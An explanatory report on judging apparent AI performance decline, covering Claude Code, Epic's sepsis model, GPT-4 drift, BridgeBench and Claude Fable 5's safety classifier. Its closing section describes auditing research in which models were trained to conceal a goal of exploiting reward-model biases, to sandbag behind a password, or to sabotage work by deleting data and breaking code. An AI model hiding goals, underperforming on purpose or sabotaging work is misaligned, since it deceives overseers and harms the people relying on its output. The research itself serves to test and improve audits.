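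LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes the seven-week gap between the first change and the full explanation. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a consultancy, says in the article that during an incident, developers most want to know that someone is investigating, even before anyone has found the cause. A notice saying so would have been useful in March, when customers couldn't tell whether the problem was in the tool, their instructions or their own code.

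Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable would go through a longer trial period and reach users gradually.

More Anthropic staff would also use exactly the same build as customers. This is sensible, but it would not have been enough to reveal the 26 March bug, which stayed hidden when engineers tested the public build. They would also have needed to use the affected customers' display settings and leave a session idle for an hour before returning to it. Anthropic credits the eventual diagnosis to people who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

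## A hospital sepsis warning model: clinicians and a validated system

Nurses and doctors also have to judge whether an AI system is working, and their mistakes can harm patients. One well-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is far simpler than the language models behind Claude Code and Codex. It comes with Epic Systems' electronic health record software, and by 2021 hundreds of US hospitals were using it.

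Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids is associated with fewer deaths, so hospitals want a warning before the condition becomes obvious.

### From a health record to an alert

Epic released the original model, a logistic regression, in 2018. It applies fixed weights to data from the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and medications, and converts the weighted total into a risk score from 0 to 100. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

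The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and triggers an alert if the score is at or above a chosen threshold. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8. A committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, set it at 6, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

What happens after an alert depends on the hospital. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two emergency departments where the alert went to a physician. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a different model, for children, whose alert interrupted a nurse and prompted the staff to call a "sepsis huddle" about the patient.

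Epic claimed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Epic's figures mean that the model would rank about eight in ten such pairs correctly. A model that guesses gets an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

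### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues carried out what they described as the first independent validation, using 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalizations. The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range.

The published figures imply the following counts of hospitalizations at Michigan's threshold.

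| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score reached 6** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **Score stayed below 6** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. About seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis.

Clinicians recognize sepsis themselves, so they may have caught cases that the model missed. An alert also adds little when treatment has already begun. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalizations.

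The other 37 are a problem because clinicians who see too many false alerts may stop paying attention to the correct ones, which is called alert fatigue. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an earlier, rule-based tool that produced so many false alerts that clinicians disengaged from it. The developers chose a threshold for its replacement that would limit false alerts, and the replacement detected 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had aimed for.

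### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan study did not account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It told Fierce Healthcare that Michigan's low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that its customers' administrators can see the full formula.

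A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts, but it would also miss more than 67% of the cases. EHRIntelligence reports on a study of five other hospitals, where thresholds of 8 to 10 made the model more specific. At those thresholds, it missed a higher share of true cases and gave later warnings than two older scoring rules. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients.

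Differing definitions of sepsis explain more of the disagreement. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, attributed the discrepancy to Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers accept that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but consider billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A code records that a patient had sepsis during a stay but not when it began, so an evaluation based on codes can credit the model for a high score that came too late to be useful.

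### Scores that followed the clinicians' own suspicion

Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They evaluated the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. Each evaluation counted fewer of the model's scores than the one before. The last counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

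| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before anyone suspected sepsis, the model did slightly worse than guessing. A flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the study.

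The likely reason is that the model's inputs include treatments. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the record, and the score rises. The doctor then gets an alert for a condition she already suspects, and the evaluation counts it as a successful prediction. Such orders came before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases. Some of the drop may not reflect a flaw in the model, since the record contains less information early in a stay and any model would have less to work with.

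Much of the validated system's apparent accuracy thus seems to have come from its operators' judgement. Evaluators usually compare a model with clinicians by checking whether they agree, but agreement is weak evidence that the model works if it has been copying the clinicians.

### The pause in April 2020

The Michigan validation used patients from before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the weaknesses it found existed before the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) write in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the pause followed nurses' reports of overalerting.

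They then checked the nurses' impression against the number of alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients in the hospitals** | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| **Alerts per day** | 953 | 1,363 |
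| **Share of patients with an alert** | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. This would raise the share of patients with an alert even if the model's behaviour had not changed, but it can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients had been generating alerts, the earlier 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have come to 14%, not 21%. The number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

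The nurses were therefore right that there were more alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy during the surge, so their study does not show whether more of the alerts were wrong. COVID-19 patients were often extremely ill, and Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found that 28.2% of hospitalizations with the virus at five Massachusetts hospitals involved sepsis associated with it. Some of the extra alerts may well have been correct but of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis.

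### Dataset shift

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give a more definite explanation in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They write that the hospital had to deactivate the model because of spurious alerts, which they attribute to dataset shift. When dataset shift occurs, even an unchanged model can perform worse because the data it receives no longer match the data used to develop it.

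In this case, they argue, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients with a certain pattern of fever and fast breathing have bacterial sepsis, and the model has learned to flag the pattern. Then 100 COVID-19 patients arrive with the same pattern, and only two of them have bacterial sepsis. The model flags all 200 patients, as it was built to do, but the share of correct alerts falls from 20% to 11%. Repeating the original validation on the old patients would still give the same good result.

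Dataset shift plausibly explains what happened at Michigan, and one of the letter's authors chaired the committee that switched the model off. But the letter contains no data on the accuracy of the alerts, and the later count of alerts, which Singh also co-wrote, describes dataset shift only as something that "could have" caused the increase.

Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to notice when a model's predictions don't fit their own clinical judgement, and to ask whether anything about their patients or practice is unusual or has recently changed. Their checklist covers changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. It includes these examples:

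| What changes | Example | What clinicians can report |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | An update to the health record alters the definition of a variable | The model behaves differently for some patients after the update |
| **Setting** | A hospital starts using a model in outpatient clinics | The outputs seem less sensible there |
| **Treatment** | Statins make older predictions of heart disease inaccurate | The model regularly overestimates or underestimates risk |
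| **Patients' behaviour** | After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms ask for tests | An unusual trend among the people coming in |

A hospital committee should make it easy for clinicians to file such reports and tell them what it did in response. It should also monitor the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy, because some changes are too gradual or too technical for anyone on a ward to notice.

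This is sensible advice, but the letter does not measure how often clinicians' reports turn out to be right, though studies of doctors' and nurses' gut feelings about patients address a related question. A single false alert is not a sign of dataset shift at a hospital where seven in eight flagged patients don't have sepsis in an ordinary year. A sudden change in the number or kind of false alerts is more informative. The letter also warns that people can come to rely on a model too much, citing a system for reading mammograms that made radiologists less likely to detect disease.

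A mismatch can also exist from the day a hospital installs a model, so staff have no earlier period of better performance to compare it with. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running a model in a new setting without showing its output to clinicians, and checking its predictions against what happens.

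### What the nurses' reports contributed

The nurses' reports of too many alerts led to the pause. Neither published account gives the number of reports, or indicates whether the nurses thought the model had become less accurate or whether the committee checked a sample of alerts before it acted. Neither account connects the nurses with the 2021 validation, which Wong, Otles and colleagues carried out because hundreds of hospitals were using a model that nobody had adequately evaluated.

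Pausing the alerts was still reasonable because nurses were overloaded and the hospital could switch them back on. Michigan had resumed alerts from the original model before it adopted a new version in November 2024.

The pause could have harmed patients whose sepsis an alert would have caught. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pools 18 studies of various alert systems, found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. Epic's original model probably offered much less benefit. It flagged 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, about four a week, and an alert would not have saved all of them. But the committee may not have had this figure in April 2020, and the number could have been different during the pandemic.

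### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees, trained on each hospital's own data to predict sepsis by a clinical definition. These changes address two of the main criticisms of the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, again including Michigan's. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. This time the external results roughly agree with Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. When the researchers moved the cutoff to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and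 0.90.

These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the study's definition of sepsis required orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a clinician to place those orders. But the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four systems, which suggests the effect was small.

False alerts remain a serious problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains why a model with a good AUC can be tiresome to use. Evaluation by patient usually counts only the highest score from each stay, and by that measure the new version had an AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospitalizations. The AUC fell to 0.62 when each prediction was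 judged separately, which is closer to what a nurse encounters, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours and have a nurse or a team screen the rest. Silencing reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. They also recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

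The four health systems kept the original model running silently after the change, so the two versions could be compared directly. Health systems commonly do less, adopting sepsis tools without any validation of their own. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

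## Reports of decline that were wrong or wrongly explained

The nurses at Michigan were right that alerts had increased, and most of the other operators described so far had also noticed something real. But two widely shared reports of decline relied on misleading comparisons. In 2023 a test seemed to show that GPT-4 had almost completely lost the ability to recognize prime numbers, and in April 2026 another seemed to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was making nearly twice as many errors as a week earlier. Users who complained in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was broken had better evidence, but the decline they noticed probably came from a safety filter in front of the model.

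### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023, many of GPT-4's keenest users were convinced that it had got worse since its release in March. That July, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of the model that OpenAI offered through its API. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while that of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

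Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They then tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost every number in both sets composite. GPT-3.5 had changed from usually answering composite to usually answering prime.

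A model with no skill could produce the original result by ignoring the number and saying "prime" 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

| | Accuracy on primes | Accuracy on composites | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March** | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| **June** | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

On primes alone its accuracy collapses, but it is no worse than before at telling the two kinds of number apart.

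The March version's answers looked like real calculations. In one, it correctly listed the primes that might divide 19,997, then said that none did, without showing any division. The June version ignored the instruction to reason and usually just said "No", so the average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4. Kapoor speculated in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that OpenAI might have given the model more composite numbers in later training, changing its default guess. OpenAI declined to comment on the paper.

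Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, and the revised paper reports 84% for March and 51% for June. If half of the questions were about composites and the results on primes stayed the same, the March version must have got about 70% of the composites right and the June version nearly all of them:

- March: (97.6 + 70.4) / 2 = 84
- June: (2.4 + 99.6) / 2 = 51

The June score is about what a model would get by always answering "composite". The March score is well above chance, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the versions were "equally awful". The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that the model could not use shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version may have recognized easy composites, such as even numbers, and guessed at the rest.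 In that case GPT-4 did get worse at this task, but by far less than the original figures suggested.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behaviour). A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat for each update. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so companies do it regularly, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. A model's behaviour is therefore likely to change a good deal between updates while its capabilities stay much the same.

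Distinguishing a change in behaviour from a loss of capability helps in diagnosis because a change in behaviour may have a simple fix, such as a new prompt. A loss of capability is harder to confirm, because testers can't try every prompt, and one they haven't tried might still produce a good answer. Even if the capability remains, it is of no use to users when no ordinary request brings it out.

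Chen and colleagues tested the models' programming on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs automatically, and asked for "the code only". The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting triple quotation marks around its code to format it for display, and LeetCode could not run the result. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalized the model for helpful formatting, because nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. Chen and colleagues then removed the extra text and tested the code again.

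| | Answers as delivered | Extra text removed |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, March** | 52% | 52% |
| **GPT-4, June** | 10% | 70% |
| **GPT-3.5, March** | 22% | 46% |
| **GPT-3.5, June** | 2% | 48% |

The objection was correct, since there was no sign that GPT-4 had become a worse programmer. (The rise from 52% to 70% is only nine more correct answers out of 50, so it is not strong evidence of improvement either.) But the June version had disobeyed a simple instruction. Someone reading the answer in a chat window might have preferred the new format, but a company's software would have stopped working if it passed the answer straight to a computer.

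Other tests in the paper found changes that chance can't explain. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the two runs differed on only 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. In June it still used the brackets but capitalized the word, and a program that looks for "[yes]" may not recognize "[Yes]".

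Some changes were improvements. An automated research assistant built on GPT-4 gave the expected answer to 1.2% of its questions in March and 37.8% in June. The March score was low partly because the software could not read the format of the model's replies. The June version of GPT-4 was also harder to trick into answering harmful questions. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse, which is more cautious than many headlines about his paper.

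The paper therefore gave good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but poor evidence that it had become less capable. It gave no evidence for the rumour that OpenAI was weakening the model to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting this. That July, OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse even when most of its measures improved. Developers could avoid sudden changes by staying with a fixed, dated version of the model, but OpenAI kept each one available for only a few months.

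Newer models present the same difficulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can update the model behind an API name without changing the name. The paper also criticizes the studies it reviews, including that of Chen and colleagues, for not stating how small a change their methods could detect.

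### BridgeBench and Claude Opus 4.6

In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced on X that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", gaming slang for deliberately weakened. The model's score on the benchmark's test for invented facts had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% since the previous week, dropping it from second place to tenth. BridgeMind took this as proof that Anthropic had reduced the model's reasoning.

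As Okoth (2026) reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft soon found that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that difference came from a single invented fact, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs to measure how much the score varied by chance.

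If all 30 tasks counted equally, the model's average on the 24 new ones was

(30 × 68.3 − 6 × 85.4) / 24 ≈ 64%

so the new tasks were simply harder for it. This estimate is rough, because the published figures don't quite fit together. Six tasks with an average of 87.6% should not have produced an original score of 83.3%, unless BridgeMind and Calcraft weighted the tasks differently. Either way, a difference of about two points on six tasks is no evidence of a decline.

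Yet Claude Code, the product in which many programmers used Opus 4.6, did have problems that spring, and some came from changes that reduced its reasoning. BridgeMind's suspicion was therefore partly right about the product, even though its test did not support it. Anthropic had undone two of those changes, at least for some customers, in the week before the viral post, so if anything, Claude Code was probably improving around the time the benchmark seemed to show a collapse.

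Calcraft's criticism removed one piece of evidence for a decline but provided no evidence against one. Readers who already thought a fault likely, perhaps because of the logs Laurenzo had published, had no reason to think it less likely after learning that BridgeBench had changed its questions.

### The return of Claude Fable 5

The complaints about Fable 5 came after a break in service, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. Three days after the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests for signs of a possible cyberattack. When the classifier blocks a request, the user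 is notified and the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic warned on 30 June that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some users of the reinstated model soon called it broken.

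Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, measured Fable 5 before and after the suspension. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports the June results, and its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares them with the July ones. APEX-SWE tests software engineering, and APEX-Agents tests longer tasks from professional services.

| Share solved on the first attempt | June | July |
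|---|---|---|
| **APEX-SWE, all tasks** | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| **Building and connecting systems** | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| **Debugging** | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| **APEX-Agents** | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The overall fall in APEX-SWE is unlikely to be due to chance. Mercor gives a margin of ±6.2 points for the June score. If this is the usual 95% margin and the July score has a similar one, the drop of 10.7 points is about 2.4 standard errors. About nine-tenths of the drop comes from debugging, one of the areas where Anthropic had predicted false positives, presumably because looking for the cause of a failure in code resembles looking for a weakness to attack.

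Mercor does not report how many tasks the classifier redirected, but its figures allow a rough estimate. In June, Opus 4.8 was 26 points behind Fable 5 on debugging. Suppose that Fable 5 itself had not changed, and that a share f of the debugging tasks, neither easier nor harder than the others, went entirely to Opus 4.8. Then

69.7 − 26f = 50.3, so f ≈ 0.75

If the blocked tasks had all failed, a smaller share would be enough:

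69.7 × (1 − f) = 50.3, so f ≈ 0.28

The real share may be between these, since a task can also go wrong when another model takes over halfway through. Reports that the classifier was sending many tasks to a weaker model are therefore plausible, at least for debugging. To confirm the cause, someone would have to repeat the test with the new classifier switched off, which customers can't do.

### Flat votes and a broken tool

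Votes on Arena, a website where people choose the better answer from two unnamed models, reportedly stayed mostly flat after Fable 5 returned. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) does not include a before-and-after comparison, but it records that from 12 July the model's scores for coding, images, documents and search counted only votes cast since 1 July. The change was sensible because the June votes were for a service with a different classifier.

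Flat votes would not contradict the complaints, because people on Arena ask about many subjects and a classifier for cyberattacks affects few of their questions. An average can hide a large drop in one area, as it did with the original June release. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every blocked question counted as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, many of which had triggered the classifiers, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

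"Broken" was still an exaggeration for most users. On APEX-SWE, the reinstated Fable 5 remained 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported on 7 July that it also led that benchmark, which takes the quality of the code's design into account, by 29.1% to 25.0%. People who used it mainly for debugging had more reason to call it broken, because the model sold under the same name had seen its lead over Opus 4.8 on Mercor's debugging tasks shrink from 26 points to about 7.

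Whether the delivered system had malfunctioned depends on what its users could expect. Anthropic intended the classifier to block some harmless requests, announced this before the model returned, and promised a notice each time it happened. The decline was therefore a disclosed trade-off, like the lower reasoning setting in Claude Code. But Anthropic did not say how often the classifier would block harmless requests, and few readers of its announcement would have guessed that the success rate in debugging might fall by almost 20 points. The service was working as designed, but customers who felt misled about the size of the effect had a reasonable complaint.

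The case for a malfunction was stronger in June. At launch, Anthropic had hidden some safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. After researchers criticized this, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Before then, a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or a safeguard had intervened. When classifiers in Claude Code passed a task to Opus 4.8, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so even professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been scoring.

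Anthropic has continued to adjust the classifiers. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the newer Opus 5 answers blocked requests, which presumably makes each false positive less of a problem for the user. Because of these changes, a score from July may no longer reflect how the service performs.

### Why an unchanged system can seem worse

Chance is the best-supported reason for perceiving a decline that has not happened. Evidence for it includes the disagreement of 2.8% to 7.0% between identical runs of GPT-3.5 and the differences of several points between runs of the same model in the repeated programming tests described earlier. Such variation can be very noticeable to one person. Suppose that a model succeeds on 80% of a programmer's tasks and she gives it ten a day. On about 3% of days it will fail at least five of them. Over 20 working days, roughly half of all such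 programmers will have at least one day that bad, so if the model has many users, plenty of them will always have just had one.

The same arithmetic can make early results look too good. People who happen to get excellent results in their first week are more likely to keep using a model and recommend it. Their later results will on average be closer to the model's normal standard, which they may see as a decline.

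Some evidence also supports harder tasks as an explanation for apparent decline. In the BridgeBench case, the apparent decline came mostly from a change in the questions, though it was a benchmark result and not a person's impression. OpenAI found that Codex users were connecting more external tools to their projects, and the engineer whose logs Laurenzo published had greatly increased his workload. These observations show that people's use of a tool changes over time, but they don't measure how much of the complaint that change explains.

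There is much less evidence for fading novelty, the idea that users become less impressed by answers of the same quality as they get used to a model. Commentators plausibly suggested this about both GPT-4 and Claude, but nobody in these episodes measured users' enthusiasm separately from the quality of the answers. A related explanation is that users who were impressed by a model's fluency may start to check its work more carefully and discover mistakes that were always there. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who doubted the rumours about GPT-4 in 2023 favoured a version of this explanation, but they offer no data for it. Users who check more carefully also judge the model more accurately than before, even if they are wrong that it has changed.

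Rumour affected how people interpreted evidence. Before the paper on GPT-4 appeared, a widely read post had claimed that OpenAI was weakening the model to cut costs. Some users took the company's denial as gaslighting, and then took the paper as confirmation, though the paper did not address the claim. This does not show that a rumour can make the same answer look worse to a reader. The rumour may only have prompted people who were already dissatisfied to speak up, or given a common explanation to complaints that had different causes.

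Irrelevant details can influence judgements of quality. When Arena began turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons in 2026, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The second preference may be partly justified, since a consistent style can be an advantage, but an answer's position has no bearing on its quality. Arena now corrects for both effects statistically, but a user who compares today's answer with a memory of last month's has no such correction.

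### What false alarms cost

A wrong explanation can lead people to the wrong remedy. A developer who believed in July 2023 that GPT-4 had lost the ability to program might have paid for another model or rebuilt a product. On Chen and colleagues' problems, a few lines of code to remove the extra text would have raised the success rate from 10% to 70%. Similarly, a Fable 5 user who thought the model had got worse might rewrite a good prompt instead of checking whether the classifier had passed the request to Opus 4.8.

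Investigating these reports also takes up engineers' time. OpenAI has not published how much time it gave to the 2023 complaints, but its week-long investigation of Codex gives some idea. A search for a problem that doesn't exist could easily take longer, because engineers will never find a cause that lets them stop.

Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to believe true ones, as Willison's surprise at Anthropic's August 2025 notice suggests. The BridgeBench post probably had the same effect in April 2026, when people with good evidence about Claude Code were still trying to get an explanation. Nobody has measured this effect.

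The most disruptive reaction in these episodes was to a suspected fault in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the method the Amazon researchers found was real but minor. It reports that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the researchers' one example of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, though it says government testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong both before and after the change. If the company is right, all users lost access to the model for 19 days because a small fault was overestimated, and those who returned to it for debugging got worse service. But the government had to act before much of this testing was complete, and a serious fault could have done far more harm than the interruption.

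## Experiments in which the fault was planted

In the cases so far, someone had to work out afterwards what had gone wrong, and outsiders could rarely check the explanation. Researchers who plant a fault themselves know from the start what is wrong with the model, so they can see whether other people discover it.

In an auditing game, a red team trains a flaw into a language model that otherwise behaves normally. A blue team then examines the model without knowing what the flaw is and reports what it thinks is wrong. A referee can grade the report against the known flaw.

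### A secret goal and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed these games as a way to check audits. They trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to keep that goal secret. Because of these biases, reward models give high scores to some answers that people wouldn't want. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams discovered the secret goal.

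*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public copy of the model that other researchers built later. They trained it on synthetic documents and examples of the behaviour, then trained it further to discourage it from admitting anything. The copy ended up with dozens of habits that all served one purpose. The GPT-5 models' goblins also came from a reward signal, but nobody had planted them, so OpenAI had no known answer to check its diagnosis against.

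Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI system that played the original game after the human teams. It could talk to the model, search the model's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which look for recognizable concepts in a model's internal activity. In one run, the internal activity suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the system confirmed this with a test. Anthropic found that the data search and the interpretability tools were both key to winning. Customers who suspect a fault in a commercial model usually have neither and can only talk to it.

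### Games with healthy models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, included healthy models because auditors can't raise a false alarm if every model is faulty. The planted flaw was sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. In the main game, two of the five models sandbagged and the other three were healthy. Each sandbagger had a secret password that restored its performance, so the red team could prove that the ability was still there. The red team could also give any model harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

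The blue team had three or four members and 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity to find signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three healthy models. Guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues blame the team's reliance on transcripts and prompting, because the harmless oddities made healthy models look suspicious.

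The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But the training also improved some healthy models, and the team's final score was two out of five, so they must still have been wrong about at least two of the three healthy ones.

Removing the flaw was easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, which doesn't require first proving that any exists. Anthropic had followed similar reasoning in September 2025 when it reversed a suspect change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault.

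Auditors did much better in a game that Anthropic ran on its own release process. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Two other versions were healthy. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and simulated tasks. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five models correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each healthy model.

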